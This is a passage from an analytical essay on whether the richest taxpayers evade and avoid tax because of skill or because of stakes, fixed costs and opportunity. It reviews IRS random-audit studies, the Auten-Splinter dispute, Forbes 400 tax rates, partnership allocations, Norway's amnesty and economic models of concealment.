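Suppose the owner of an S corporation has it pay for a family holiday and deduct the cost as business travel. The company then reports too little profit on its own return and on the form it sends to the owner and the IRS. The owner copies the figure correctly onto a personal tax return. An auditor who compares the personal return with the form will see that they match, and will discover the false deduction only by examining the company's books. Reck, Risch and Zucman (2021) report in *Response to a Comment by Auten and Splinter* that auditors doing random audits also examined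 the business's return in less than 4 percent of cases involving pass-through income, typically when the business was small and simple.

Random audits of the businesses themselves are rare. Partnerships were last audited this way in 1982, when auditors found 26 percent of income unreported. For S corporations, Guyton and colleagues use audits of 4,515 returns from tax years 2003 and 2004. The auditors found that these companies had left out 19.5 percent of their true net profit, whereas the audits of individuals had found only 4.6 percent of pass-through income missing. Overstated deductions accounted for 69 percent of the missing profit and unreported sales for 26 percent.

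A sole proprietor might use these same methods, which matters for the skill premise. Guyton and colleagues refer to offshore and pass-through evasion together as "sophisticated evasion". Members of the same team write in the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Tax evasion at the top of the U.S. income distribution* that the top 1 percent are "much more sophisticated" than everyone else at evading tax. Some of the arrangements are complicated, especially partnerships that own other partnerships, but overstating a company's expenses requires no unusual ability. The owner benefits because the auditor is unlikely to open the company's return.

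The IRS also rarely audits the business itself. In 2019 it audited about 0.05 percent of partnerships and S corporations, down more than 80 percent from 2011. That year it audited 0.37 percent of individuals with incomes below $25,000.

The S corporation audits also found less evasion at the top. Large S corporations, meaning the top tenth by assets, left out about 15 percent of their profit at most levels of owner income, but only about 5 percent when the owner was in the top 0.1 percent. Among smaller companies, the rate was around 30 percent for owners between the 90th and 99.5th percentiles and much lower for the highest earners. Some of the decline among smaller companies may be real, because a top earner's small company often receives speaking or consulting fees, which the payer may report to the IRS, and it may be a minor source of the owner's income.

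With large companies, it is harder to tell whether the owners comply more or the auditors missed more evasion. A chain of shops or car dealerships takes far more work to audit than a dentist's practice, and the IRS used the same routine procedures for both. Distinguishing the two explanations requires evidence about the same owners that doesn't depend on routine audits.

### Who used micro-captives and easements

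In 2016 and 2017 the IRS issued notices requiring participants in micro-captive insurance and syndicated conservation easement schemes to disclose their involvement on a special form. Guyton and colleagues could therefore count participants without relying on auditors to find them. They identified 12,874 S corporation owners who disclosed micro-captive arrangements between 2017 and 2020, and 26,117 people involved in the easement transactions.

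Many of the disclosures probably involved evasion, though not all did. An internal IRS review judged most of the micro-captive filings abusive. In 98.2 percent of the easement filings for 2018, the tax deduction exceeded the amount the investors had put in, and on average it was 4.9 times as large.

Participation in both schemes rises sharply with income, even within the top 1 percent. This fits Guyton and colleagues' proposal that concealment has a fixed cost, which is easier to justify at higher incomes. Almost all of the very highest earners who used micro-captives owned large S corporations, and the companies of such owners had looked unusually honest in the random audits. At least part of that apparent honesty therefore seems to reflect limits on what the auditors could find.

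We cannot tell from these two schemes how much the auditors missed, because only a few percent of even the highest earners took part and the disclosures came more than a decade after the S corporation audits. The 0.6 percent figure also leaves out the kind of evasion found in the easement cases, since it measures only unreported income and an inflated charitable deduction lowers the tax on income the person has reported.

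### Three estimates of what the audits missed

To estimate the true distribution of evasion, Guyton and colleagues add offshore and pass-through income to what the random auditors found. They do this under low, benchmark and high assumptions. The benchmark assumes that Americans held $1,058 billion in tax havens in 2007, hid 95 percent of it from the IRS, and earned a taxable return of 6 percent:

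$$\$1{,}058\text{ billion} \times 0.95 \times 0.06 \approx \$60\text{ billion}.$$

It also assumes that pass-through businesses did not report 20 percent of their business income, 5 percent of their capital gains, and 3 percent of their dividends and interest. It subtracts the pass-through evasion that random audits had already found at the business level, to avoid counting it twice.

The table gives their assumptions and results, before any adjustment for differences between auditors.

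| | Random audits alone | Low | Benchmark | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American wealth in havens | not included | $750bn | $1,058bn | $1,500bn |
| Share hidden from the IRS | not included | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Taxable return on hidden wealth | not included | 4.65% | 6% | 11% |
| Pass-through business income left out | only what auditors found | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1 percent's share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |
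| Share of its own income that the top 1 percent left out | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
| Top 0.01 percent's share of all unreported income | 0.6% | 2.1% | 7.5% | 14.5% |

In all three cases the top 1 percent evade much more than the random audits suggest. But in the low case they evade at about the same rate as everyone else, a little over 5 percent of income. That would not be enough to support the gradient premise, because correcting the audits would only have removed the apparent fall in the evasion rate at the top.

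The low case is cautious but not absurd. It takes the S corporation audits at face value, including the low rates of under-reporting that auditors found among the highest earners, and applies that pattern to all pass-through businesses. The benchmark instead assumes that people at every income level under-report the same share of their pass-through business income. This may well be closer to the truth, given how little the auditors could see in large companies. But it is an assumption, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two cases' estimates for pass-through income.

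It also affects what we can infer about skill from the benchmark. If a business owner with an income of $300,000 and one with an income of $30 million both leave out 20 percent of their business profits, neither is better at evading. The top 1 percent still have a higher overall evasion rate, because much more of their income comes from businesses. The gradient in the pass-through part of the benchmark therefore reflects where people get their income, not differences in how richer and poorer owners behave.

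The benchmark rate stops rising and declines within the top 0.1 percent, where pass-through income is mainly investment income, which the researchers assume people report more fully. Dividing each group's unreported income by its total income gives a rate of about 11 percent just inside the top 0.1 percent and about 10 percent in the top 0.01 percent. In the low case, the decline starts within the top 0.5 percent, and the same calculation gives about 3 percent for the top 0.01 percent. The top 0.01 percent has a much higher rate than the rest of the top 1 percent only in the high case, where it fails to report roughly a fifth of its income.

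The high case relies partly on the assumption that hidden wealth is distributed among Americans as it is among Scandinavians. The benchmark weights the Scandinavian pattern and the American disclosures equally. Because these estimates use the leaks as an input, they can't independently confirm them. The FATCA reports offer some independent support, although they also cover declared accounts. They suggest that the top 0.01 percent own about 33 percent of the haven wealth belonging to individuals and partnerships, close to the benchmark's 36 percent and well above the low case's 23 percent.

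In the benchmark, pass-through businesses account for about $130 billion of unreported income in 2007, more than twice the offshore amount. Even if the crackdown had ended offshore evasion completely, the share of income that the top 1 percent leave unreported would still exceed the random-audit estimate. Under the low assumptions, it would be 4.3 percent.

### Adjusting for auditors who miss things

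Audits also miss evasion by people who aren't rich. One auditor may notice a waiter's undeclared tips or a builder's cash payments that another would miss, and official estimates have long tried to allow for this. The IRS compares auditors using a method called detection-controlled estimation. If some consistently find more than others on similar returns, the difference indicates how much the others miss.

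The method assumes that the IRS assigns returns to auditors effectively at random. Otherwise, an auditor might find more evasion only because managers give that person the worst cases. The method also assumes that the best auditors detect all evasion. Statisticians can then estimate how much evasion the IRS would have recorded if the best auditors had examined every return.

Reck and colleagues give a simple example. Suppose that 10 percent of auditors find all the evasion on the returns they examine, while the other 90 percent find only a fifth of it. Together they find

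$$0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.20 = 0.28,$$

or 28 percent of the true amount. Multiplying the detected total by $1/0.28$, or about 3.6, gives the right answer for the whole population.

The adjustment is similarly large in the real data. Guyton and colleagues estimate that it raises under-reported income from about 4 percent of true income to 10.7 percent, or $975 billion a year in 2012 dollars. Auditors therefore never found most of the evasion in the official figures. If some of the toughest auditors demand more tax than the law requires, the method will also count their mistakes as detected evasion and multiply them.

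The second assumption is hardest to defend for the highest earners. Even a careful auditor can't find a foreign account without information about it. During the crackdown, the IRS obtained some of this information through a special court-approved summons, which required it to attest that it could not detect the evasion otherwise. Whether auditors examined a pass-through business also seems to have depended mainly on audit procedures and the type of business, and much less on the individual auditor. Comparing auditors can't reveal evasion that all of them miss, so Guyton and colleagues add their offshore and pass-through estimates to the adjustment, after subtracting an allowance for overlap.

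The method was also designed to estimate a national total, so it doesn't show which income groups the undetected evaders belong to. Guyton and colleagues try several assumptions. The low one is that undetected evasion has the same distribution as detected evasion, which leaves little of it at the top. The benchmark is that undetected evasion of each type of income follows the distribution of that income. If the top 1 percent receive a given share of all capital gains, for instance, they also account for that share of the undetected evasion on capital gains. The high assumption treats all business income as one type, which moves evasion from sole proprietors to the richer owners of partnerships and S corporations.

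The results depend heavily on this choice. Before the researchers add offshore or pass-through estimates, the top 1 percent's share of unreported income is 12.0 percent under the low assumption, 23.8 percent under the benchmark and 32.9 percent under the high one. The estimated evasion rate within the top 0.1 percent varies by about 10 percentage points across the assumptions.

Under the benchmark assumptions, under-reporting rises from about 10 percent of true income in the bottom 90 percent of the distribution to 16 percent at the 99th percentile, then stays level or falls. This is probably the best single estimate for the United States in those years, and the pattern is much gentler than the one in Scandinavia.

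### The dispute with Auten and Splinter

The economists Gerald Auten and David Splinter think even this overstates the rich's share of unreported income. In their work on long-run income inequality, they estimate that the top 1 percent account for about 18 percent of it, and that this share stays constant over time. The top 1 percent receive roughly a fifth of all taxable income, so on this estimate they evade at slightly less than the average rate.

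The disagreement predates the American evasion study. In *David Splinter responds to Saez and Zucman* (Marginal Revolution, 2020), Splinter defends the estimate, arguing that the way he and Auten allocate unreported income agrees with special audit studies. He also calls that allocation the most consequential difference between their inequality estimates and those of Thomas Piketty, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, who find more inequality.

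In 2021 Auten and Splinter criticised an early draft of the study by Guyton and colleagues. That draft multiplied the evasion auditors had found on each return by a fixed number for each type of income and broad class of taxpayer. Auten and Splinter pointed out that a taxpayer with a large amount of detected evasion has probably had a thorough auditor, who left little to find. Multiplying that amount by three or more would count evasion that didn't exist and push the taxpayer up the income ranking. They proposed multipliers that fall from 8 for people with very little detected evasion to 1 for people with the most.

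In the example with two kinds of auditor, critics of the uniform multiplier are clearly right about individual returns. The correct multiplier is 1 for a taxpayer who had a thorough auditor and 5 for one who had a typical auditor, so a uniform 3.6 is wrong for both. Reck and colleagues reply that the errors run in both directions. A heavy evader who had a typical auditor receives too small an adjustment and so ranks too low. Whether the method overstates or understates evasion at the top depends on which kind of error has the larger effect.

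Reck and colleagues tested this with the audit data. When they applied Auten and Splinter's multipliers to each person's total income, estimated evasion by the top 1 percent fell, as the critics had predicted. When they applied a similar sliding scale separately to each type of income, the estimate stayed about the same or rose. They prefer the second version because the official method also treats types of income separately. That is reasonable, but the conflicting results mainly show that the data do little to settle how much the top 1 percent evades.

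In a technical paper attached to the December 2025 version, Guyton and colleagues accept part of the criticism, acknowledging that it identified an important gap in understanding of the method. The new version replaces the multipliers with the explicit assumptions described above. They also find that the method in the 2019 official tax-gap study in effect distributes undetected evasion in the same way as detected evasion. This is the low assumption, and it is closer to Auten and Splinter's position than the draft they criticised was.

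The two sides also disagreed about how much pass-through business income owners under-report. Auten and Splinter argued for about 15 percent, rather than the 20 percent in the draft. They relied partly on an earlier IRS analysis of the S corporation audits, which had given a rate of 12 to 16 percent. Reck and colleagues found that this analysis had divided the missing income by the sum of all profits and losses, with the losses counted as positive numbers. For example, if one company made a profit of $100, another lost $20, and together they hid $16, the missing amount would be 13 percent of $120 but 20 percent of their net profit of $80. Reck and colleagues needed the rate as a share of net profit, so they recalculated it and got about 19 percent.

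This settles most of the argument about the size of pass-through evasion, at least if partnerships resemble S corporations, but not the question of who evades. Auten and Splinter objected that allocating evasion in proportion to reported income would assign too much of it to people who report high incomes, who may be unusually compliant. Reck and colleagues answer that they allocate evasion by rank in true income, and that the people at those ranks need not be the ones who reported the most. That answers the objection as stated, but they still assume that the evasion rate is the same at every income level.

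Piketty, Saez and Zucman (2024), in *Income Inequality in the United States*, also object that Auten and Splinter's inequality estimates assign a growing amount of untaxed partnership income to sole proprietors, who are much less rich than the partners. This income is untaxed because generous depreciation rules let businesses deduct the cost of equipment and buildings. If they are right, the error affects estimates of inequality, but it isn't evidence about whether partners break the law.

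The two sides disagree less about offshore evasion than their dispute suggests. Guyton and colleagues describe Auten and Splinter's later discussion of how offshore evasion affects the income distribution as broadly consistent with their own benchmark. According to Reck and colleagues, the 2021 critics did not dispute the basic finding that random audits miss a substantial amount of evasion at the top.

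The remaining gap depends partly on the starting assumptions. After adding offshore and pass-through evasion and adjusting for auditors, Guyton and colleagues put the top 1 percent's share of unreported income between 21.9 and 39.4 percent. Auten and Splinter's 18 percent is below that range, plausibly because their audit data leave out most offshore and pass-through evasion. But it is only 3.9 points below the range, which itself spans 17.5 points. The top 1 percent would evade at slightly more than the average rate if their share were 21.9 percent, and at nearly twice the average rate if it were 39.4 percent. The available audits do not show which figure is closer to the truth.

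## Legal avoidance and the tax rates of the richest households

A low effective tax rate is only indirect evidence of lawful avoidance, because a legislature may have set low taxes on the kinds of income that rich people receive. The rate also depends on what counts as income. The richest Americans pay a lower rate than the average person under some definitions and a higher rate under others.

### Matching the Forbes 400 to their tax returns

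*Forbes* magazine publishes an annual list of the 400 richest Americans. In *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025) matched 98 percent of the people on the 2010 to 2020 lists to their income, estate and gift tax returns. For 2019 they also found the returns of many private businesses these people owned. Their main results cover the richest 0.0002 percent of households, which they call the "top 400", although the group contained 367 households in 2018 to 2020. Average wealth in the group was about $8 billion.

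The study's measure of income, "economic income", counts a business's profit as its owners' income in the year the business earns it. Someone who owns a tenth of a company that makes a $1 billion profit has $100 million of economic income from it, even if the company pays no dividend. The researchers take profits from financial accounts where they can, because taxable profits are often lower. They add wages and half of the gains from selling assets. To calculate the tax rate, they divide federal, state, local and foreign taxes by this income. They assign corporate tax to the shareholders, a method Saez and Zucman defend at length in *Distributional tax analysis in theory and practice*.

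By this measure, the top 400 paid 23.8 percent of their income in tax in 2018 to 2020, while the population as a whole paid 30.2 percent. The richest 100 paid 22.0 percent and the next 300 paid 26.6 percent. The study puts the rate for people with very high salaries at about 45 percent. This is the sum of the top federal, Medicare and typical state rates, so it is the legal rate on an additional dollar of salary, not a rate measured from tax returns.

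### How business profits avoid the individual income tax

Suppose a founder owns all of a company that makes $100 million before tax, and also a pipeline partnership whose accounts show a profit of $20 million. If the government taxed all of this at once, the company would pay 21 percent corporate tax, or $21 million. The founder would pay 20 percent on the remaining $79 million as dividends ($15.8 million) and 37 percent on the partnership's profit ($7.4 million). Excluding state taxes and surcharges, the total would be $44.2 million, or 36.8 percent of the combined $120 million profit.

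Now suppose the company keeps most of its profit and pays a dividend of only $10 million. The tax on dividends falls to $2 million, and the overall rate falls to 25.3 percent.

The partnership then buys equipment. Its accounts spread the cost over the equipment's life, but tax law allows it to deduct the full cost immediately. Its tax return may therefore show a loss of $10 million while its accounts show a profit of $20 million. If the founder plays an active part in the business, this loss cancels out the dividend income. Only the $21 million of corporate tax is left, so the rate is 17.5 percent.

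The profits that stay in the company make its shares more valuable, but the founder owes tax on that gain only when she sells. If she keeps the shares until she dies, no one ever owes that tax, because a US rule called stepped-up basis lets her heirs disregard the gain.

The data on the top 400 resemble this example. The listed companies they owned paid out 19 percent of pre-tax profits as dividends, and their private corporations about 7 percent. Their pass-through businesses together reported a loss for tax purposes. S corporations that reported tax losses had 72 cents of profit in their accounts for each dollar of those losses. The income on the group's tax returns was 42 percent of its economic income, compared with about 70 percent for the whole population.

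In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) used company filings to examine the four richest Californians. From 2019 to 2025 these four gained $723 billion in wealth and sold shares with taxable gains of $11.8 billion, or 1.6 percent of the increase. In 2019, 2020 and 2023, Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, sold no shares in its parent company, received no dividends from it and had salaries of $1 a year, while their shares of its profits came to about $10 billion each. In total, the four paid 19.5 percent of their economic income in tax, compared with 31.4 percent for the country.

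Rich people can also pay their living costs by borrowing against their shares instead of selling them. *The Economist*'s column *Some billionaires pay too little tax* (2026) describes how this could postpone income tax indefinitely. The four Californians made little use of it, pledging only $3.1 billion of shares as collateral over the seven years. They could avoid selling shares mostly because they spent little relative to their wealth.

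The timing of the low rates weakens the skill premise. Between 2010 and 2017 the top 400 paid about 30 percent, roughly the same as everyone else. In 2017 Congress cut the corporate tax rate from 35 to 21 percent and let businesses deduct the whole cost of equipment at once. The group's rate then fell to 24 percent, so its entire gap with the average appeared after the law changed. The new law is a more likely cause than a sudden improvement in billionaires' ability to find loopholes.

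### Splinter's corrections

David Splinter, who had already disagreed with Zucman and Saez over how to allocate unreported income, also disputes this study. In his summary in Marginal Revolution's *David Splinter on how much tax billionaires pay*, he puts the top 400's tax rate 13 percentage points above the overall rate. The table shows the steps from one result to the other, in percent and percentage points, as published by the Cato Institute, a think tank.

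| | Top 400 | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Balkir and colleagues' estimate | 24 | 30 |
| Leave "pure" capital gains out of income | +3 | |
| Divide family fortunes among several tax returns | +8 | |
| Add state and local taxes missing from the data | +3 | |
| Count government transfers as income and subtract refundable credits from taxes | | −5 |
| Splinter's estimate | 38 | 25 |

The largest correction is for fortunes that *Forbes* may credit to one person even though siblings and children own part of them. These relatives file their own returns, so comparing one person's taxes with the whole family's income would make the tax rate look too low. This reasonable objection applies most clearly to listed shares, because the researchers took the size of each person's holding from *Forbes*. It applies less clearly to private businesses, which provide about half of the group's income. For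 these, the researchers scaled up the business income on the matched people's own returns, which should already exclude most of what relatives own. How much of the 8 points is justified depends on how Splinter's adjustment treats those businesses.

Splinter's correction for capital gains looks weaker. Pure gains are increases in share prices that don't come from profits the company has kept. Balkir and colleagues included about $57 million of these gains in an average income of $452 million. Removing the gains from income but still counting the tax paid on them raises the rate from 23.8 to about 27 percent, which is the size of Splinter's correction. According to Balkir and colleagues, removing both the gains and the tax on them leaves the rate virtually unchanged.

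Splinter's last step counts payments such as Social Security as income, as many official statistics do. This lowers the average person's tax rate without affecting the rate for billionaires, and it accounts for about a quarter of the difference between the two results.

Other definitions give different results, even with the same tax records. As a share of the income people report on their returns, the top 400 paid 57 percent in taxes and the population paid 44 percent. If every increase in wealth counts as income, the top 400 paid 21.2 percent from 2010 to 2019 and the population paid 21.5 percent. The White House's *What is the average federal individual income tax rate on the wealthiest* (2021) arrived at 8.2 percent because it counted unsold gains as income but included only the federal individual income tax. Counting charitable gifts as a voluntary tax would add 11 points to the 23.8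 percent.

McBride, in *US Effective Tax Rates Remain Highly Progressive, Despite Some Economists’ Claims*, objects to counting profits that owners have not received. He also argues that the low rate is temporary, because 2020 was a pandemic year and because a business that deducts its equipment immediately has less to deduct later. The point about deductions is right for a single purchase, but a business that keeps investing keeps getting new deductions, and the top 400 reported net partnership losses throughout the 2010s. Boll and colleagues estimate that the tax rate on income from California billionaires' large holdings of listed shares fell from 26 percent in 2019–2022 to 21 percent in 2023–2025. These estimates show no sign of a rebound, though the fortunes come mainly from technology companies and may not be typical.

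The dispute was still open in 2026. *The Economist*'s column reports that Zucman thinks Splinter made mistakes, and Boll and colleagues continue to use the 24 percent figure.

Both sides find that the tax rate falls at the very top of the wealth ranking, which matters for the gradient premise, though they use different comparison groups. Splinter estimates that the top 0.01 percent by income pay 45 percent, 7 points more than his figure for the 400 richest by wealth. Balkir and colleagues find that the richest people's rate is 21 points lower than that of the highest-paid workers. Splinter calls the decline modest and unsurprising, since the tax system targets income rather than wealth.

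### Holding companies in Europe

The richest households also pay below-average tax rates in the European countries with comparable studies. Balkir and colleagues cite estimates that the richest Dutch households pay under 20 percent, while taxes take 45 percent of national income in the Netherlands. They cite similar rates for billionaires in Sweden and Norway. In France, according to Zucman's figures in *The Economist*'s column, billionaires pay about 25 percent and the average person pays 51 percent.

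European billionaires pay even less individual income tax than American ones. In France, the tax comes to about 2 percent of their economic income, compared with 11 percent for the American top 400. They usually own their shares through a personal holding company, which collects the dividends. The owner pays income tax only on money taken out of the company, so dividends can accumulate there for decades.

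The same arrangement is expensive in the United States. After a public outcry over the banker J.P. Morgan paying no income tax for two years running, Congress imposed a special tax in 1934 on the undistributed income of personal holding companies. The tax has gaps. For example, Warren Buffett's listed company, Berkshire Hathaway, has not declared a cash dividend since 1967. But a simple and well-known arrangement that works under French law mostly fails under American law, so the difference between the two countries' figures is not evidence that French billionaires are more ingenious.

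### Dividing income inside a partnership

Partnerships are a better place to look for ingenuity, because the partners can decide who receives which kind of income. *Who Benefits from Partnership Flexibility?* (Love 2023) describes a partnership with two equal owners, a person and a tax-exempt organisation, that earns $100 of interest and $100 of long-term capital gains. If each owner takes half of both, then at current top rates the person pays 37 percent on $50 of interest and 20 percent on $50 of gains, or $28.50. If the person takes all the gains and the organisation takes all the interest, each still receives $100, but the tax falls to $20.

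To prevent this, the law requires an allocation to have "substantial economic effect" apart from saving tax. Applying that test requires knowing the partners' agreement and their circumstances. Tax returns contain neither, so Love could measure how much tax such allocations save but could not tell which were illegal.

In the published version, Love (2025), in *Who Benefits from Partner Flexibility?*, estimates the net saving at over $200 billion between 2011 and 2020, or about $20 billion a year. Only 6 percent of firms account for it, and they are generally large and complex. Investment managers and other partners who work for the business saved another $100 billion by taking their pay as a share of profits, which the law often taxes at the lower rate for capital gains. (Fund managers' pay in this form is known as carried interest.)

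The savings go mostly to people with very high incomes. In *Tax avoidance among large, complex partnerships in the United States*, Mitchell (2025) cites an earlier draft by Love in which the top 1 percent by income received 66 percent of the benefit and the top 0.01 percent received 28 percent. Love estimated the total benefit at $331 billion in that draft, so the shares may differ a little in the final version. Love also found that 44 percent of partnerships could have saved tax through their allocations, but most of them did not. Mitchell suggests that they could not afford the necessary advisers.

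If the top 0.01 percent received 28 percent of $20 billion, each household received about $300,000 a year on average. That is a little over 1 percent of the group's average income of $25.2 million, as estimated by Guyton and colleagues, so flexible allocations by themselves lower its tax rate by only about one percentage point. Love (2023) expects that owners save considerably more by moving assets in and out of partnerships to postpone tax, but did not measure those savings.

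These allocations come closer than retained profits to exploiting a rule against its purpose. The problem has been "a well-recognized concern since the 1950s", according to Love's abstract, as quoted in TaxProf Blog's *Love Presents Who Benefits From Partnership Flexibility?* (2025). To benefit today, a partner needs a suitable co-owner and a competent lawyer.

### What Norwegian evaders did after they stopped

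If rich people evade and avoid tax because they are good at getting around rules, those who lose one method should find another. *Tax evasion and tax avoidance* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 1,447 people who used Norway's tax amnesty. Most of them came forward after Norway began signing agreements to obtain information from tax havens, so the pressure to stop evading came from outside.

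The researchers followed these people's tax records and compared them with those of other Norwegians of similar wealth, income and age. At the time of disclosure, reported wealth rose by about 60 percent, reported income by 25 percent and taxes by 30 percent. The increases persisted for the four years the study tracked. Before the amnesty, the evaders paid about 20 percent less tax than other people with the same wealth and labour income. Afterwards they paid the same or slightly more.

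Under Norwegian law, the evaders could have recovered some of the money by moving wealth into housing or unlisted companies, which the wealth tax valued at a fraction of their market price. They could also have put shares into a holding company or left the country. The researchers found no increase in any of these, apart from a small rise in new holding companies shortly before disclosure. The result was the same for the wealthiest evaders and for those who disclosed the most.

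The evaders were probably not already using every lawful method available, since many people at the very top of the wealth distribution did not use these methods. Lawful avoidance rose strongly with wealth, but evaders had avoided tax about as much as equally rich people who never used the amnesty, so there is little sign that they were unusually good at it.

This is some of the better evidence against a general talent for exploiting tax rules, but the evaders may have used methods that the researchers could not observe. People who confess may also be less determined to escape tax than those who don't. Adjusting the sample to match the wealth of the HSBC clients hardly changed the results, but that cannot correct for differences in determination. *The Compliance Effects of the Automatic Exchange of Information* (2026) found a similar lasting increase, of about 50 percent, in the wealth that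 Swiss amnesty users reported.

### Intended reliefs and discovered gaps

For the skill premise, it matters whether a low tax rate comes from using a relief that the legislature wrote or from finding a gap that nobody intended. The lower corporate tax rate is not avoidance, and the immediate deduction for equipment is clearly an intended relief. Congress wanted businesses to invest more, and it made the deduction permanent in 2025.

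Until 2009 Norway reduced the wealth tax for people whose combined income and wealth taxes exceeded 80 percent of their taxable income. This was presumably meant to protect people who owned a lot but earned little. Wealthy Norwegians could qualify by choosing investments that paid no dividends, which met the wording of the rule but arguably defeated its purpose.

No study divides the low rate of the American top 400 between intended reliefs and discovered gaps, but the published figures allow a rough calculation. Estates are one place where gaps probably matter. When unmarried members of the Forbes 400 died, the declared value of their estates averaged 39 percent of the *Forbes* estimate, a difference that Balkir and colleagues attribute to techniques for undervaluing assets. Deductions, mainly for charity, reduced the taxable part to 45 percent of the declared value, and the tax took 39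 percent of that:

$$0.39 \times 0.45 \times 0.39 \approx 0.07,$$

or 7 percent of the person's wealth. Valuing the estates at the *Forbes* figure would multiply the tax by about two and a half. But few members of the group die in any year, and spouses inherit tax-free, so estate and gift taxes come to only 0.6 percent of the group's annual income. Full valuation would raise this to about 1.5 percent, adding roughly one point to the overall tax rate.

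Corporate tax leaves more room for avoidance. The companies that the top 400 own paid about 16 percent of their profits in tax, partly because some shift profits to tax havens. If they had all paid the 21 percent federal rate, the group's overall tax rate would have been about 3 percentage points higher. Some of that difference comes from deductions and credits that Congress intended, so 3 points probably overstates the effect of gaps in the law. Partnership allocations might account for another point, if they matter as much to the 400 as to the top 0.01 percent by income.

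Together these account for about 5 of the 21 percentage points that separate the top 400 from highly paid workers. The estimate leaves out the partnership methods that Love could not measure, so the true figure may be higher. Most of the remaining difference comes from the lower tax rates on business profits, the immediate deduction for equipment, and the rule that owners pay no individual tax on a corporation's profits until they receive dividends or sell their shares.

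One could object that Congress never meant postponement and stepped-up basis to combine into a permanent exemption. On that view, much more of the difference would count as a gap in the rules. Even so, any owner of a growing company can use that gap by keeping the shares, without having to discover anything.

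## Stakes, fixed costs, opportunity and the supply of concealment

A steep gradient in evasion can arise among people who are equally good at evading tax if they differ in how much they have to hide, where their income comes from, or whether a bank will accept them as clients. Economists have modelled each of these factors, and the models differ in their predictions of who evades and how much each evader hides.

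### When evasion pays

Most economic work on evasion starts from a model that Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo published in 1972. In *An Evasive Topic*, Sandmo compares the taxpayer's decision to an investor's choice between a safe asset and a risky one. Reported income is the safe asset, since the tax on it is certain. Unreported income is the risky one, since the taxpayer pays nothing on it if the tax authority never finds out, and more than the original tax if it does.

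The simplest version assumes that taxpayers are risk-neutral, which means they care only about the average outcome. Let $t$ be the tax rate, $p$ the probability of detection, and $\theta$ what an evader pays per hidden dollar on detection, including the tax itself. Hiding a dollar saves $t$ and costs $p\theta$ on average, so evasion pays if

$$t > p\theta.$$

Suppose the tax on a dollar is 25 cents and a detected evader pays 50 cents. Evasion then saves money on average if the chance of detection is below one half. Risk aversion limits how much a person hides, but as Sandmo explains, it doesn't affect whether they hide anything at all.

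Tax authorities audit the very rich far more often than everyone else, so Alstadsæter and colleagues take the model to predict that the very rich evade little. They find the opposite in data from leaks and amnesties. But the prediction depends on the size of the penalty. The IRS audited about 17 percent of the highest earners each year, and even if every audit uncovered everything, the penalty would have to be almost six times the tax to deter a risk-neutral person. With ordinary penalties, the model implies only that frequent audits make evasion less attractive to the rich than it would otherwise be.

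The condition also leaves out income. If hiding one dollar is worth the risk, so is hiding a million, and a millionaire has no more reason to start evading than a shopkeeper. On the usual assumptions about risk aversion, richer people hide more dollars, but not necessarily a larger share of their income. In this model, larger stakes alone do not explain why evasion is more common among wealthier people, but they can if evasion has a fixed cost that stays the same however much a person hides.

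### Paying to be harder to catch

Guyton and colleagues add such a cost by letting a taxpayer pay a fixed amount, $F$, to cut the probability of detection from $p_0$ to $p_1$. The taxpayer might spend it on an offshore structure, a complicated partnership or an arguable legal position. In the last case, the relevant probability is the chance that the IRS audits the return and then wins the dispute.

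For a risk-neutral taxpayer who hides a share $h$ of income $y$ either way, concealment pays if

$$(p_0 - p_1)\,\theta\, h\, y > F.$$

To take an invented example, suppose that concealment costs $50,000 and cuts the probability of detection by 0.1. The penalty is 50 cents per hidden dollar, as before, and everyone hides 20 percent of their income. The expected saving is then

$$0.1 \times 0.5 \times 0.2 \times y = 0.01y,$$

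which exceeds $50,000 only if income is above $5 million. Someone with an income of $500,000 would save $5,000 for the same fee, and someone with $50 million would save $500,000. All of them have the same ability and the same access to the scheme. Only the richest use it, because they can spread the fee over more hidden income.

People with incomes below $5 million may still evade in this example, but they don't pay to conceal it. Buying concealment turns honest people into evaders only if the risk of detection would otherwise deter them. Suppose the probability of detection is 0.55 without concealment and 0.45 with it. With a tax of 25 cents on the dollar, each hidden dollar loses 2.5 cents on average without concealment and gains 2.5 cents with it, before the fee. A person who hides 20 percent of their income recovers the $50,000 fee only if they earn more than $10 million.

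Guyton and colleagues prove more generally that, for people who dislike risk, concealment is always worthwhile above some level of income. The proof assumes that the share of income people want to hide does not shrink towards zero as they get richer. This assumption holds if they are willing to risk the same proportion of their income at every level, but not if everyone wants to hide the same number of dollars, because then the rich have no more to protect than anyone else.

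The model also implies that more frequent routine audits could push people into better-hidden evasion. They raise $p_0$, but they don't change $p_1$ if auditors can't see through the concealment. In the first example, if the gap between the two widened from 0.1 to 0.2, the income at which concealment pays would fall from $5 million to $2.5 million. Random audits could then show evasion falling at the top while true evasion was rising.

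Some methods have low fixed costs. Guyton and colleagues note, for example, that self-employed people at all income levels use cash to hide sales from auditors. The model explains why expensive methods are concentrated at the top, but it gives no reason to expect the same of cheap ones.

### Is hiding money abroad expensive?

Alstadsæter and colleagues reject a simple fixed-cost explanation for offshore evasion because the cost looks far too small. Setting up a shell company costs a few hundred dollars, and opening an offshore bank account costs even less. If the fee were $500 instead of $50,000, the income threshold in the first example would fall to $50,000, which would exclude almost no one with money to hide.

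The same is true of more realistic sums. A household with $2 million that hides 40 percent of it has $800,000 abroad. At the 4.5 percent return the researchers assume, this earns $36,000 a year. If taxes would take about half, evasion saves the household about $18,000 a year, far more than a shell company costs.

They also argue that tax authorities' lack of information does not by itself explain the gradient. Before 2008 or so, offshore banks told foreign tax authorities almost nothing about any of their customers. A household with $2 million could therefore hide assets as easily as one with $50 million, but the richer household was much more likely to do so.

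The objection is strong if the fixed cost consists only of registration fees, but an evader also has to find a trustworthy banker, take advice and live with the risk of a scandal. Some of these burdens may not grow with the amount hidden, though nobody has measured them for the households in the leaks. The micro-captive and easement schemes in the United States required more than an empty company, so a fixed cost is more plausible there than for a basic Swiss account.

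### Banks that prefer very rich clients

Alstadsæter and colleagues propose an explanation based on banks' incentives. A bank that helps people evade tax earns fees on the money it manages but risks punishment if outsiders find out. Each additional client raises that risk, for instance because there are more records that could leak. A bank can limit the risk by earning its fees from a few very rich people.

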